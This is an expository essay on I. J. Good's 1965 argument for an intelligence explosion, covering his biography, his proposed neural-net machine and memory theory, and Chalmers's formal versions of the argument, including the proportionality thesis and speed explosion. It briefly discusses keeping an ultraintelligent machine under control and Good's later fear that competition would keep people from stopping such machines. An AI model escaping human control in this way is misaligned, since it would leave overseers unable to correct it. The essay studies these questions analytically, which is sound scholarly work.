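# I. J. Good's 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion and what it assumes about designing machines

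## Good's paper and the machine it describes

An intelligence explosion is a series of machines, each designing a more capable one, that leaves human intelligence far behind. The idea starts from the premise that a machine better than people at everything the mind can do will also be better at designing machines. The British statistician Irving John Good described it in a few sentences of his 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which writers on the subject still quote. Nearly all the rest of the paper deals with how memory and meaning might work in a brain, and how an engineer might build them into a machine.

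Good (1916–2009) took a doctorate in mathematics at Cambridge in 1941 and then worked as a statistician under Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre. The IEEE Computer Society's biography, *Irving John (Jack) Good*, credits him with more than half the theory for the use of Colossus, an early electronic computer that the codebreakers used against German teleprinter traffic. *A Conversation with I. J. Good* (Banks, 1996) records that Good and Turing also discussed machine intelligence and automatic chess there. After the war Good worked briefly on the computer at Manchester University, returned to secret government work, and from 1967 was a professor of statistics at Virginia Tech. Virginia Tech's *In Memoriam* (2009) stresses his contribution to Bayesian inference, the approach to statistics in which a probability measures a degree of belief and changes as evidence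 arrives.

Good told Banks that two things provoked the paper. One was a 1949 book by the psychologist Donald Hebb on how networks of brain cells might learn. The other was the Perceptron, an early artificial neural network by Frank Rosenblatt, which Good had evaluated for IBM during a few weeks of consulting at the end of the 1950s. He gave talks on the material in October 1962, at a conference on biocommunications in Los Angeles, and in January 1963, at the winter meetings of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. He finished a first draft in April 1963 and a slightly amended version in May 1964. The paper came out in volume 6 of *Advances in Computers*. Scholars usually cite it as Good (1965), after the copyright date, though some bibliographies list it as Good (1966).

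Good had written about the intelligence explosion before 1965, and his paper cites three of those earlier pieces: a 1951 review, in the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society*, of a book by D. R. Hartree; a 1959 IBM research report, "Speculations on perceptrons and other Automata"; and "The social implications of artificial intelligence", an essay in the anthology *The Scientist Speculates*. His reference list dates the anthology to 1963, but the IEEE biography dates it to 1962.

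### The passage

Good describes the intelligence explosion in the second section of his paper, which takes up about four of its fifty-eight pages. He first defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". A machine that beat every mathematician and chess player but translated badly would not qualify, because the definition covers all intellectual activities. Nor would a machine that was only slightly better than the best person. The definition concerns only performance, not how the machine works, whether it is conscious or what goals it has. It compares the machine with a single person, however gifted, rather than with a laboratory or a company.

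Good then states the design premise, that "the design of machines is one of these intellectual activities". He introduces it with "since", as something the reader will grant, and gives no argument for it at that point. If the premise is true, an ultraintelligent machine, which surpasses people at every intellectual activity, also surpasses them at designing machines, and so "could design even better machines".

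Good then moves from what the machine could do to what would happen. He writes that there "would then unquestionably be" an intelligence explosion and that human intelligence "would be left far behind". "Unquestionably" is a strong word for a paper with "Speculations" in its title. Good gives no rate or number of steps, so a reader cannot tell from the passage whether the process would take an afternoon or a century.

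In the last sentence, Good concludes that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People could still invent for pleasure, but they would not need to. Good assumes that people will have to learn from the machine how to control it. The machine must already be cooperative to tell them, so people would need some control over it before they could ask how to keep that control. The condition applies only to the claim about the last invention; on Good's account, the explosion follows whether or not the machine is docile.

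Later writers often leave out the condition, as the documentary filmmaker James Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. The philosopher David Chalmers, for example, ends his quotation of the passage just before it. Without the condition, the passage reads as a more confident promise than Good made. He opened the paper by declaring that "the survival of man depends on the early construction" of such a machine, but a few pages later he allowed that the human race might become redundant. He grew gloomier with age. Barrat reports a 1998 biographical note in which Good suspected that "survival" in his opening sentence should now read "extinction", because international competition would keep people from stopping the machines.

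### The first machine

Good promised no blueprint. He sketched only the first ultraintelligent machine, because he expected such machines to design all the later ones. By his figures, the human cortex contains about five billion neurons, each with thousands of connections. He thought computers would probably reach a pulse rate a million times that of the brain, but the brain does vastly more things at once than any computer of the time could. The machine would therefore probably have to be "ultraparallel", with millions of units working at once. However, because neurons are unreliable, a machine with dependable parts might need far fewer operations than a brain performs. To be definite, Good assumed the machine would be an artificial neural net.

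A neural net consists of many simple, connected units. Each unit adds up the signals it receives from other units and sends out its own signal if the total is high enough. The connections differ in strength, so some signals count for more than others, and some connections are inhibitory, meaning that their signals make the receiving unit less likely to send its own. The net's behaviour depends on these strengths rather than on written instructions for each task, and the net learns when the strengths change.

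Connecting so many units was a practical obstacle, and Good suggested using radio. Each unit might contain a tiny transmitter and receiver with a very short range. Two units would connect by working on the same frequency or on close ones. The accuracy of the tuning would represent the strength of the connection, and the machine would learn by improving the tuning. In the interview with Banks, Good said the scheme would save an enormous amount of wiring, if it was possible at all.

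Good also gave the net a large ordinary computer "at its beck and call", to handle any operations a programmer could reduce to formal rules, and a slow, high-capacity, multimillion-dollar system for looking up stored information. He thought these would add little to the total cost, which he expected to be very high. At ten dollars for each artificial neuron, simulating all the neurons in a human being would cost about a hundred billion dollars.

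Good estimated what an ultraintelligent machine would be worth and how much anyone would pay to build one. His unit was the "keynes", based on a paper on economic growth in which C. F. Carter put John Maynard Keynes's value to the world at 100,000 million pounds or more. Good guessed that the machine might be worth a million times as much, a "megakeynes", but added that the value could be negative. He doubted that anyone would put up more than a thousandth of a keynes, or a hundred million pounds, and thought even that might be hard to raise without building the machine first.

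Good wanted the machine to be fluent in ordinary language, chiefly so that a human instructor could teach it quickly and it could later teach the instructor. It would also translate, and perhaps write fine prose and poetry at high speed. He thought it very possible that scientific imagination depends on natural language, or on something closer to it than to formal logic.

The machine would learn language much as a child does. Good expected that a net with the right settings would learn from experience by positive and negative reinforcement. Reward makes the machine more likely to repeat what it has just done, and punishment makes it less likely. He left the settings to a mixture of speculation, theory and experiment. He advised making the machine something of a robot, perhaps with sight, touch and artificial limbs, so that its teacher would have something tangible to work with. He found a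 baby's first familiarity with objects and sounds more remarkable than anything later in its intellectual development, and he inferred that most of the struggle would go into building a machine with the intelligence of an ape.

Good specified how the connections in the net should change. Each connection would have a fixed set of possible strengths. A connection that had just helped to switch another unit on or off would have a small chance of moving up one step, and one that had been idle for some time would have a small chance of moving down one. If these chances were larger, the strengths would change too quickly for the machine to be useful. The downward steps account for forgetting. They also keep the connections from all drifting up to the maximum, which would erase the differences that store the memories.

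### The subassembly theory

In the paper's longest section, about twenty pages, Good sets out a theory of how a brain remembers, which he hoped the machine's designers could use. The theory modifies Hebb's idea of the cell assembly. In the version Good adopted, a cell assembly is a large number of neurons, spread through the cortex, that become active together for about half a second and inhibit the rest while active. An assembly often represents a word or a familiar phrase. A train of thought is a sequence of assemblies, with one dominant at any moment, so a ten-second sentence takes about twenty.

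Good added a smaller unit, the "subassembly", which is a group of neurons within an assembly that are more densely connected to one another. Subassemblies typically stay active for about ten seconds after their assembly has broken up, so part of a thought persists after the next one has begun. The subassemblies still active from the last several assemblies, together with current sensory input, determine which assembly becomes active next. On this theory, two ideas are associated largely to the extent that their assemblies share subassemblies.

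Good applied the theory to people who can recite hundreds of digits of pi. Suppose the brain has one assembly for each digit from 0 to 9. The 5 that follows 415926 cannot depend on the 6 alone, because other digits also follow 6 elsewhere in pi. But if no run of six digits occurs twice in the first 500, the last six digits always determine the next one. Each of those six assemblies has left subassemblies active, and the older ones have faded further. The brain therefore has a record of the digits and their order, which is enough to bring up the 5. Good saw a possible test of this, since the slowest pace at which the reciter could still go on would show how long the subassemblies last.

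Long-term memory works differently in the theory. It lies in the strengths of the connections, which persist when the activity has died away.

Good also used the theory to explain meaning in physical terms. A statement's meaning to a listener is, roughly, the set of subassemblies it leaves active, since those affect what the listener thinks next. People tend to remember what they heard but forget the wording, and Good thought this was efficient. If every proposition had a hundred possible wordings and a brain stored only wordings, a single association between two propositions would require 100 × 100, or 10,000, associations between sentences. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to store meanings to avoid these extra associations, as people do.

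Good said more than once that all this was conjecture. He hoped the theory would contribute to psychology even if the first ultraintelligent machine had no large neural net.

### The date, and the machines of 2026

Good judged it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Until then, he thought, the best intellectual work would perhaps come from people and computers in very close partnership, and the results by about 1980 would attract large grants for the next stage. Good lived to see the century end without such a machine. A computer had beaten the world chess champion, but no machine came near to surpassing people at every intellectual activity, and no intelligence explosion had begun.

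Good's description of the machine has proved more accurate than his predicted date. The large language models of 2026, the programs behind AI chatbots, are very large artificial neural nets. They run on chips that carry out many operations at once, learn by changing the strengths of connections, and handle ordinary language easily. Their developers use reward and penalty for part of the training, and many of the models can use ordinary software and search stores of documents, much as Good's machine would have done. But the first and largest stage of training is unlike a childhood. The net processes an enormous quantity of text and learns to predict what comes next, without a body or an instructor. An exact calculation sets the size of each change in strength, whereas Good relied on occasional random steps. The units don't need radio because they are numbers in a computer's memory rather than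 separate devices, and a program calculates the effect of each on the others. Developers also did not base the models on the subassembly theory. Most of the models keep track of earlier text by a method called attention, which compares each word directly with the words before it and does not depend on traces that fade within seconds.

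## The case that better designers build better designers

Good's argument takes up two sentences of his paper. In numbered steps, it is:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person, however clever, at every intellectual activity (Good's definition).
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity (the design premise).
3. So an ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at designing machines.
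4. So an ultraintelligent machine could design a machine better than itself.
5. So there would be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Step 3 follows from the definition and the design premise. Step 4 also depends on the fact that people designed the first ultraintelligent machine. Chalmers (2010) spells out the reasoning in *The Singularity*. If the machine is a better designer than any person, it can design a better machine than the best one people can design. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so it is no better than the best they can design. It can therefore design something better than itself.

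### The missing steps

Step 5 does not follow from step 4, partly because a better machine is not necessarily better at designing machines. A superb aircraft, for example, cannot design anything. If an ultraintelligent machine designed only translators and chess programs, each might be the best of its kind, but the series would end because none of them could design another machine.

The step also has to repeat. Good's comparison with people supports only the step from the first machine to the second, because people did not design the second. Suppose the first machine is a 10 per cent better designer than the people who made it, the second is 5 per cent better than the first, and the gain keeps halving without end. Every machine is then a better designer than its maker, but none is ever as much as 22 per cent better than people.

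A parody makes the same weakness easy to see. Chalmers's *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012) describes a discussion in Berkeley where a teacher in the audience proposed a "superteacher", someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Teachers can teach other teachers, so a superteacher could teach even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone will believe this, though the argument has the same form as Good's. Chalmers doubts that we could train a superteacher at all. He also doubts that a teacher who is 10 per cent better produces pupils who are 10 per cent better, especially as the pupils approach the limits of a human brain. A defender of Good can reply that machines have no such fixed limit, but that is a claim about machines and does not follow from the form of the argument.

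Finally, the argument requires that a machine able to design a better one actually does so. Good briefly considers a machine that refuses. Chalmers uses "defeater" for anything that keeps an intelligent system from using its ability to create other intelligent systems. Defeaters can be circumstances, such as a war or an energy shortage, or motives, such as the machine not wanting a successor or people forbidding one. Chalmers thinks motives are the more likely obstacle. He deliberately keeps the definition narrow, because if a defeater were anything that prevented an explosion, "there will be an explosion unless a defeater stops it" would be trivially true.

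With these additions the argument becomes:

1. People build a machine that can design a better designer of machines than itself.
2. Every later machine in the series can do the same, by a margin that does not dwindle.
3. Each machine does what it is able to do.
4. So the series continues until its machines are far better designers than any person.

This version is valid and doesn't require an ultraintelligent machine, which Good uses only to start the series. Chalmers notes that the series could in principle start from a system far less intelligent than a person, provided it could improve itself or design something better. The new conclusion is narrower than Good's because it covers only design ability. To show that human intelligence as a whole falls behind, Good would have to add that better designers are also better at other things. His definition guarantees this only for the first machine.

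### One person and many

Step 4 also has a gap. Good's definition compares the machine with individual people, but no single person designs a modern computer. Suppose a thousand engineers design the first ultraintelligent machine, and it can do the work of fifty of the best of them. It would far surpass every engineer on the team, but working alone it would still be less capable than the team as a whole, so it might well be unable to design a machine better than itself.

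Vinding (2020), in *When Machines Improve Machines*, makes this point with an example from the software engineer Ramez Naam. Intel uses many hundreds of people and a great deal of software to design each generation of its microprocessors. Faster chips allow better simulations and let the software do more of the design work, which helps Intel design the next chips. In 2010, Naam counted such companies among the greater-than-human intelligences that already exist and improve themselves. He added that none had achieved runaway self-improvement, noting that growth at Intel and Google had slowed as they got larger.

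The slowing growth is weak evidence against Good, because Intel's engineers did not become any cleverer as its chips became faster. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, argues that the same is true of history in general. People have reinvested the gains from farming, science and computing, but never in larger or faster brains, whereas an AI could reinvest its gains in the equivalent for itself. Naam's example is better evidence that the machine has to outperform the whole company and its tools.

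Other writers have reached similar views. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) separates an individual's intelligence from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems that includes the use of technology. Techne has grown enormously while individual intelligence has changed little. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang argued in a 2021 essay that recursive self-improvement happens in human civilisation as a whole rather than in individuals. De Vries quotes and largely accepts this claim in *Until Its Time Comes*. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) ask what "human scale" could mean, given that human intelligence is already collective. They give the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the system did for the economy. The system was more capable than the scribe. If these writers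 are right, Good was wrong to measure his machine against individual people.

The simplest reply for a defender of Good is that people can copy the machine. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, built this into a forecast in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He set separate milestones for a machine with roughly the problem-solving ability of one person, a machine with the capacity of the whole computer science community, and a machine with many times that capacity. Training the first machine would be expensive, but training the next would cost very little, because one machine's memory can be transferred to another. Solomonoff thought it would take not much more than ten years to get from the single machine to ten thousand duplicates, which he estimated would roughly match the world's computer scientists.

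A program is much easier to copy than the machine Good described. It can be copied onto another computer, while duplicating a net of physical radio units would mean building a second net, and Good doubted that anyone would pay for even one. Evans and colleagues report that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, can already start copies of themselves, give each a part of the job and combine the results. Copies of one designer might all have the same blind spots, but Evans and colleagues expect them to take on different roles and to disagree usefully, as people do in a good team.

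Solomonoff suspected that far fewer than ten thousand would do. He wrote in an afterthought to his paper that two experts in one head are better than two in one room. Scientists who work together have to put their ideas into words, which carry little of what each knows. The parts of a single large machine could access one another in full detail, so a machine with *n* times the capacity might do much more than *n* times the science. This was a conjecture, but Good's definition does put different kinds of expertise in one machine. The machine surpasses the best chip designer at chips and the best mathematician at mathematics, and no member of a human team combines the two.

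Another reply is to read "far surpass" strongly, so that a machine qualifies only if it surpasses any laboratory as well as any one person. That closes the gap by definition, but it also raises the standard for the first ultraintelligent machine, which people would presumably build later, if at all. It also makes another of Good's remarks much bolder. In 1962 B. V. Bowden had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to construct human brains by the usual method. Good thought Bowden had overlooked the intelligence explosion, and judged it "fairly probable" that if a machine of ordinary intelligence were possible, one could have ultraintelligence at double the cost. It's plausible enough that twice the money would buy a machine cleverer than any individual, but the claim that it would buy one cleverer than a laboratory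 needs an argument, which Good didn't give.

A defender could also suppose that the machine helps its designers. Together they can do more than the team alone, so they can design a somewhat better machine, and so on. This is hard to deny, but the early gains could be tiny. Yudkowsky describes a view, which he attributes roughly to the economist Robin Hanson, that any single AI would contribute little compared with an economy of more than seven billion people. AI would then speed up growth gradually as it became cheaper and did more of the work. Growth could still become very fast, since on Hanson's figures the world economy might eventually double in somewhere between a month and a year.

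For machines that are programs, the best of the replies is that they can be copied. But Good's argument then also requires enough computers to run the copies, and the copies together must be better at design than the people and tools that made the original.

### Chalmers's version

Chalmers set out to state the argument so exactly that a sceptic would have to say which premise was false. He begins with three levels. "AI" is a system at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The outline is then:

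1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++, before too long.

Each line includes the qualification "absent defeaters". "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers chose both figures to be cautious. He provisionally assumes that one scale can measure the intelligence of any system, and that greater speed alone does not count as greater intelligence.

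He supports the first premise mainly by arguing that the brain is a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to simulate one closely. For the second, he relies on what he calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Having children is not an extendible method, because people cannot easily improve the process to produce more intelligent children. Simulating brains may not be one either, since beyond a certain point, making a simulation more faithful does not make it more intelligent. But if a learning program produced the first AI, people could probably improve the program or let it learn for longer.

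Good's reasoning comes in at the third premise. Chalmers calls the first AI+ AI₁ and its maker AI₀. The Greek letter δ (delta) stands for the difference in intelligence between them, and one system is "significantly" more intelligent than another if it is ahead by at least δ. AI₂ is a system that AI₁ creates and that is significantly more intelligent than AI₁, and in general AIₙ creates AIₙ₊₁. The argument has three premises:

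- (i) If there is AI+, there is an AI₁.
- (ii) For every *n* above zero, if there is an AIₙ, then absent defeaters there will be an AIₙ₊₁.
- (iii) If there is an AIₙ for every *n*, there will be AI++.

It follows that if there is AI+, then absent defeaters there will be AI++.

One objection to (iii) is that many steps of size δ need not add up to superintelligence. Chalmers answers by making δ a ratio and defining AI++ as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as a hundred times. If each system is 10 per cent more intelligent than its maker, the 49th generation is the first to pass that level, since 1.1^49 is about 107.

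The argument depends mostly on (ii), which Chalmers derives from three claims. Two are matters of definition: (a) each system in the series was created by the one before it and is more intelligent than it, and (b) absent defeaters, a system uses its capacity to create others. The third is the substantive claim (c) that if AIₙ is significantly more intelligent than AIₙ₋₁, it can create a system significantly more intelligent than any that AIₙ₋₁ can create.

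AI₁ is ahead of AI₀ by δ, so by claim (c) it can make something at least δ ahead of the best that AI₀ can make. The best that AI₀ can make is at least as good as AI₁, because AI₀ made AI₁. So AI₁ can make AI₂, which is at least δ ahead of AI₁. The same reasoning leads from AI₂ to AI₃, and the series continues for as long as claim (c) holds.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that the increases might shrink and converge on a limit, like the series whose total gain never reaches 22 per cent. Chalmers replied that δ is fixed, so a shrinking series does not satisfy premise (ii). The argument is therefore still valid, but McDermott had described one way premise (ii) could be false.

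The difference between one person and many also matters for premise (i), which Chalmers treats as true by definition. He defines AI+ by comparison with the most intelligent human, but AI₀ is whatever made the machine. If a company of several thousand people made it, AI₀ is the company, and the machine can be more intelligent than every individual human but no more intelligent than the company. Then δ is zero or negative and the series has no first step. Chalmers remarks, while discussing blurred borderlines, that AI₁ can be any AI+ that is more intelligent than its creator. On that reading, the series starts with the first machine, or group of machines, that is more intelligent than the whole organisation that made it.

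### The proportionality thesis

Claim (c) rests on the assumption that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis. In 2012 he stated it as the claim that, among systems of a certain class, an increase of δ in a system's intelligence yields an increase of δ in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

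This thesis is much stronger than Good's design premise. One can agree that design is intellectual work and that cleverer designers do it better, and still believe that a designer who is 10 per cent cleverer produces a machine only 5 per cent cleverer. Good's text gives no reason to prefer one figure to the other. Chalmers thought the whole case might depend on whether the thesis is true, and was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators on his paper had focused on it.

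Yudkowsky describes a similar threshold with a number borrowed from nuclear physics. In a pile of uranium, *k* is the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces by causing fissions. The reaction dies away if *k* is below one and grows if it is above one. In the first pile to sustain a reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down. For AI, Yudkowsky uses *k* to mean the return a system gets from using its improvements to make further improvements. He says he isn't arguing by analogy, and *k* for AI can't be estimated from uranium, but the example shows how much can depend on whether *k* is above or below one.

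Chalmers restricts the thesis to systems with some property φ (phi), such as an architecture, so it does not have to hold for every possible mind. It is enough that people can build an AI+ with φ, and that each system with φ can produce a more intelligent one that also has φ. The argument still works if brains and many other kinds of machine lead to dead ends, as long as one kind does not.

The thesis also does not have to hold forever. Chalmers allows *n* to stop at some *k* (a different *k* from Yudkowsky's), such as 100, provided that *k* increases of size δ are enough for superintelligence. With 10 per cent steps, 49 generations produce a hundredfold increase, and it does not matter if the 50th fails. This answers the objection that physics must limit intelligence at some point, unless the limit is low.

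These restrictions make the argument easier to defend but less informative. If φ meant only "systems for which the thesis is true", the argument would hold by definition, and the question would be whether anyone could build such a system. To persuade a sceptic, a defender has to name an architecture and give a reason to think it keeps improving.

### The argument without intelligence

Many people doubt that intelligence is a single measurable thing, especially across systems as different as a person and a program. Chalmers therefore restates the argument using a capacity *G* instead of intelligence. *G* can be anything that comes in degrees and helps a system create other systems with more of it. His example is programming ability. Good programmers can write programs that program, and it isn't absurd to think that better programmers would write better ones.

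In the formal version, *G*(x) is a positive number that measures how much of the capacity system x has. *G*′(x), read "G prime", is the highest value of *G* that x can give to a system it creates. If a team scores 100 for programming and the best program it can write scores 110, then *G* is 100 for the team and *G*′ is 110.

*G* "strictly tracks" *G*′ if, whenever system a has more *G* than system b,

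*G*′(a) / *G*′(b) ≥ *G*(a) / *G*(b).

In words, a system with twice as much of the capacity can create systems with at least twice as much. This is the proportionality thesis with *G* in place of intelligence.

*G* is "self-amplifying" relative to us if we can create a system with more *G* than we have (*G*′(us) > *G*(us)) and if *G* strictly tracks *G*′ in every system downstream from us. A system is downstream from us if it belongs to a series that starts with us, in which each system creates the next and each has more *G* than the last.

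Given those conditions the proof is short. Let AI₀ be us, let AI₁ be the best system we can create, and let δ be the ratio *G*(AI₁) / *G*(AI₀), which is greater than one. AI₁ has δ times as much *G* as we have, so by strict tracking

*G*′(AI₁) ≥ δ × *G*′(AI₀) = δ × *G*(AI₁).

So AI₁ can create a system, AI₂, with at least δ times its own *G*. Repeating the step gives

*G*(AIₙ) ≥ δⁿ × *G*(AI₀).

Because δ is greater than one, δⁿ exceeds any given number if *n* is large enough. For the programming scores above, δ is 1.1, so they are at least 100, 110, 121, 133 and so on.

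The argument so far shows only that *G* would explode, and few people would mind if machines surpassed them only at programming. Chalmers therefore adds a second capacity, *H*, for whatever we do care about, such as the ability to do science. *G* has only to "loosely track" *H*, meaning that for any level of *H*, there must be some level of *G* above which every system has at least that much *H*. *H* can grow much more slowly than *G*. If a hundredfold increase in *H* requires a thousandfold increase in *G*, and *G* grows by 10 per cent a generation, it takes 73 generations instead of the 49 needed if *H* grew in proportion to *G*. The designers need not even have more *H* themselves. A brilliant designer may be no happier than anyone else but better at creating happy systems, so happiness could increase among its creations.

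The formal version repairs two of the faults in Good's. It allows that design ability and the rest of intelligence may not increase together, and makes their connection an explicit premise. It also accounts for the difference between outperforming one person and outperforming many, if "us" means everyone who works on AI, with all their tools. The starting condition is then that this whole community can create something with more *G* than the community has. That is much harder to meet than Good's condition, which requires only that a machine surpass each of its designers individually.

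### The speed explosion

Designers can also get faster without getting cleverer, leading to what Chalmers calls a speed explosion. Suppose human-level AIs, working at their initial speed, need two years to double the speed of the computers they run on. After the first doubling, they work twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and the fourth three months. The total, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, approaches four years, so on paper the speed becomes infinite by the end of the fourth year.

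Chalmers credits the idea to Solomonoff, whose own model is mostly about cheaper computers and more numerous designers. Solomonoff wrote *c* for the size of the computer science community, increasingly made up of machines, and set it to 1 at the start. *R* is the rate of spending on machines, and *x* is the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start. He had two equations:

d*c*/d*t* = *R* × *x*

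d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *A* × *c*

By the first equation, the community grows as fast as money can buy machines to join it. By the second, the percentage rate at which computing power per dollar improves is proportional to the number of people and machines working on it. Solomonoff set *A* at 0.1733, so that a community of constant size 1 would double the power per dollar every four years, his estimate of the rate at the time. Together the equations give

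d*c*/d*t* = *A* × (*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*.

Because the community's growth rate depends on *c*², its size reaches infinity on a definite date, even though no designer in the model becomes any cleverer. Growth proportional to size would be exponential and always finite. If each year's spending would buy, at the starting price, machines equal to a tenth of the original community, the date is about eleven years away. With ten times the spending, it is less than five years away. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down before that point, and instead estimated that the community would become a hundred times as large within the eleven years.

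An intelligence explosion and a speed explosion can therefore happen separately, but they combine well. Chalmers imagines a machine that needs two years of its own working time to produce a successor twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent, and every successor can do the same.

| Generations | Years, if speed doubles each time | Years, if speed never changes | Speed | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
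| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1.21 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 6 | 8 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 3.875 | 10 | 32 | 1.61 |
| 10 | 3.996 | 20 | 1,024 | 2.59 |

The table gives speed and intelligence as multiples of the first machine's, and its speed column applies only to the case where speed doubles. A hundredfold increase in intelligence takes 49 generations, which last 98 years at constant speed but just under four years if speed doubles with each generation. Since Good gave no rate, most of the suddenness people associate with an intelligence explosion comes from assumptions about speed.

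The last few generations shouldn't be taken literally. Chalmers points out that the laws of physics rule out endless doubling, and he claims only that speed and intelligence might get far beyond ours before they reach a limit. The sum also assumes that all design work speeds up along with the machine. If every generation had to wait six months for a factory to make new chips, the 49 generations would take more than 28 years.

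Chalmers conceded in 2012 that the distinction between speed and intelligence is not perfectly sharp. He imagined a being that could do in one second what the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, did with hundreds of geniuses over five years. Such a being might use no method of thought that those scientists lacked, but he would rank it about as far above us as we are above a dog. Someone who rejects the proportionality thesis therefore still has to consider what large numbers of fast copies could do.

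## What Good meant by calling design an intellectual activity

Every version of the argument so far assumes that a more capable mind is a more capable designer. Good's reason is the design premise, half a sentence in which he calls design "one of these intellectual activities". He doesn't say that design is purely intellectual, and he makes no such claim about building machines.

An activity can be intellectual even if it involves more than thought. Chess players have to move the pieces, but nobody thinks this makes chess less intellectual, because moving a piece takes a second and teaches the player nothing. Machine designers, by contrast, often have to build something and test it, which can take months and a lot of money, because they can't work out the result in advance.

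Good's premise that design is an intellectual activity can be read in two ways. If "design" means everything designers do, including trials, then by definition an ultraintelligent machine is better than people at the trials too. But a machine would then have to be able to run a laboratory, or direct people who run one, to qualify as ultraintelligent. If "design" means only the thinking, a machine could qualify without doing any physical work, but the definition would then guarantee only that it is better than people at the thinking.

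The narrower use was familiar in the 1960s. Huppatz (2015), in *Revisiting Herbert Simon's 'Science of Design'*, quotes a definition by Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the first AI researchers. Simon held that anyone who devises a course of action for turning an existing situation into a preferred one is designing. Carrying out that course of action is a separate step. According to Huppatz, the slightly earlier Design Methods movement also treated design more as problem solving than as making physical objects. Readers in 1965 probably would not have disputed Good's premise.

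### From a specification to a working machine

In the narrowest sense, designing a new computer chip means writing its specification, a description of every circuit and its position detailed enough for a factory to follow. This takes knowledge, calculation and judgement, and it results in a document. If design means writing specifications, Good's premise that it is an intellectual activity is very hard to deny.

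Engineers normally use "design" to mean more than writing a specification. They simulate the circuits on a computer, have a factory make a few trial chips, measure how fast these run and how hot they get, look for faults and revise the specification. They may repeat this several times before they have a tested design, which is a specification they have good reason to trust. Deciding what to test and working out why a chip failed are plainly intellectual activities, but waiting for the factory to deliver the trial chips isn't.

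In its widest sense, design means all of development, including manufacture. The factory mass-produces the chips, its staff find ways to waste fewer of them, and someone puts them into computers. This work also takes plenty of thought, but if the factory needs three months to make a chip, a cleverer designer may still have to wait that long. Good can hardly have meant that manufacture is an intellectual activity.

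An intelligence explosion requires machines that have been built. Suppose a machine only writes the specification for a better designer. Unless someone builds that successor, it can't design anything and the series stops at the first machine. So the argument can't use "design" to mean specification in the premise and development in the conclusion.

Good doesn't have to claim that manufacture is intellectual, because a defender can add a separate premise that somebody will build what the machine specifies. People will have just built the first machine, so they can presumably build a second if they are willing to and can pay for it. The specification also has to be right. A machine with a complete theory of how machines behave might get it right the first time, but a machine without one would have to test its designs. The argument therefore requires that the machine be better than people at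 producing tested designs and that someone manufacture the result. Where a test means building a full-size working example, that example is already the successor, so there is no separate manufacturing stage.

A neural net must also be trained after it is built. Good wrote of a machine that might be "educable to ultra-intelligence", so a new net would have to learn before it became ultraintelligent. This applies even to nets that are only programs. Copying a program takes no factory, but if the successor has a new design, someone has to train it before anyone can be sure how good the specification was.

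### How people would design the first machine

Good described the design of the first machine as largely experimental work. People would arrive at the numerical settings of the net, and even what he called the "design philosophy", by making a guess, trying it and correcting it. The work would be most speculative at the start, which was his excuse for writing a speculative paper. He also expected that many people would have to discuss ambitious ideas, and others build on a small scale, before anyone could draw up a specification for the machine.

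A designer could use the brain as a working example, but Good admitted that the designer "has to guess" which of its features matter to how it operates and which matter only to its chemistry. The human cortex, for example, would measure about 50 centimetres by 50 centimetres by 2 millimetres if flattened. Good reasoned that thinness must have some advantage, or people would have thicker cortices, and he suspected that cell assemblies might not work in a thicker one. He wanted a mathematical proof that a sheet of this shape could hold a very large number of distinct assemblies. Failing that, he suggested an experiment with an artificial net about 50 units deep and 10,000 by 10,000 across.

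Such a net would have five billion units, as many as Good counted in the cortex, and at his figure of ten dollars each it would cost $50 billion. To settle one question about the design, people might have to build something about as large as the part of the brain they hoped to imitate. Good said they would naturally try smaller experiments first. But small experiments help only if the designer knows how the results change with size, and he pointed out that scaling the brain's settings to a model with fewer components would take theory. He therefore warned that, without advances in theory, the amount of experimentation "might be prohibitive".

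He gave a small example of how theory could help. He assumed for simplicity that a single active inhibitory connection is enough to keep a unit silent. Let *b* be the fraction of units active at any time, and *m* the number of inhibitory connections leading to each unit. A unit escapes inhibition only if none of the *m* units at the other end is active, which has probability (1 − *b*)ᵐ. Every active unit must have escaped, and some of those that escape will stay silent for other reasons, so

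*b* < (1 − *b*)ᵐ.

If a tenth of the net is to be active, *m*, the number of inhibitory connections per unit, can be at most 21. An engineer who trusts the assumptions therefore doesn't have to build nets with 30 or 50 to rule them out. Good called the example much more speculative than his theory as a whole, and only an experiment could show whether the limit holds for a real net. He expected the experiments on his theory to be "laborious and expensive".

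In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, the published version of a lecture he gave at IBM, Good (1959) reported that Rosenblatt seemed to have withdrawn all his theorems about what perceptrons could learn. That left experiment as the main way to judge perceptron designs, and as far as Good knew, nobody had properly reported the experimental results. He still wanted more theorems, because correct ones would "cut the simulation work down considerably".

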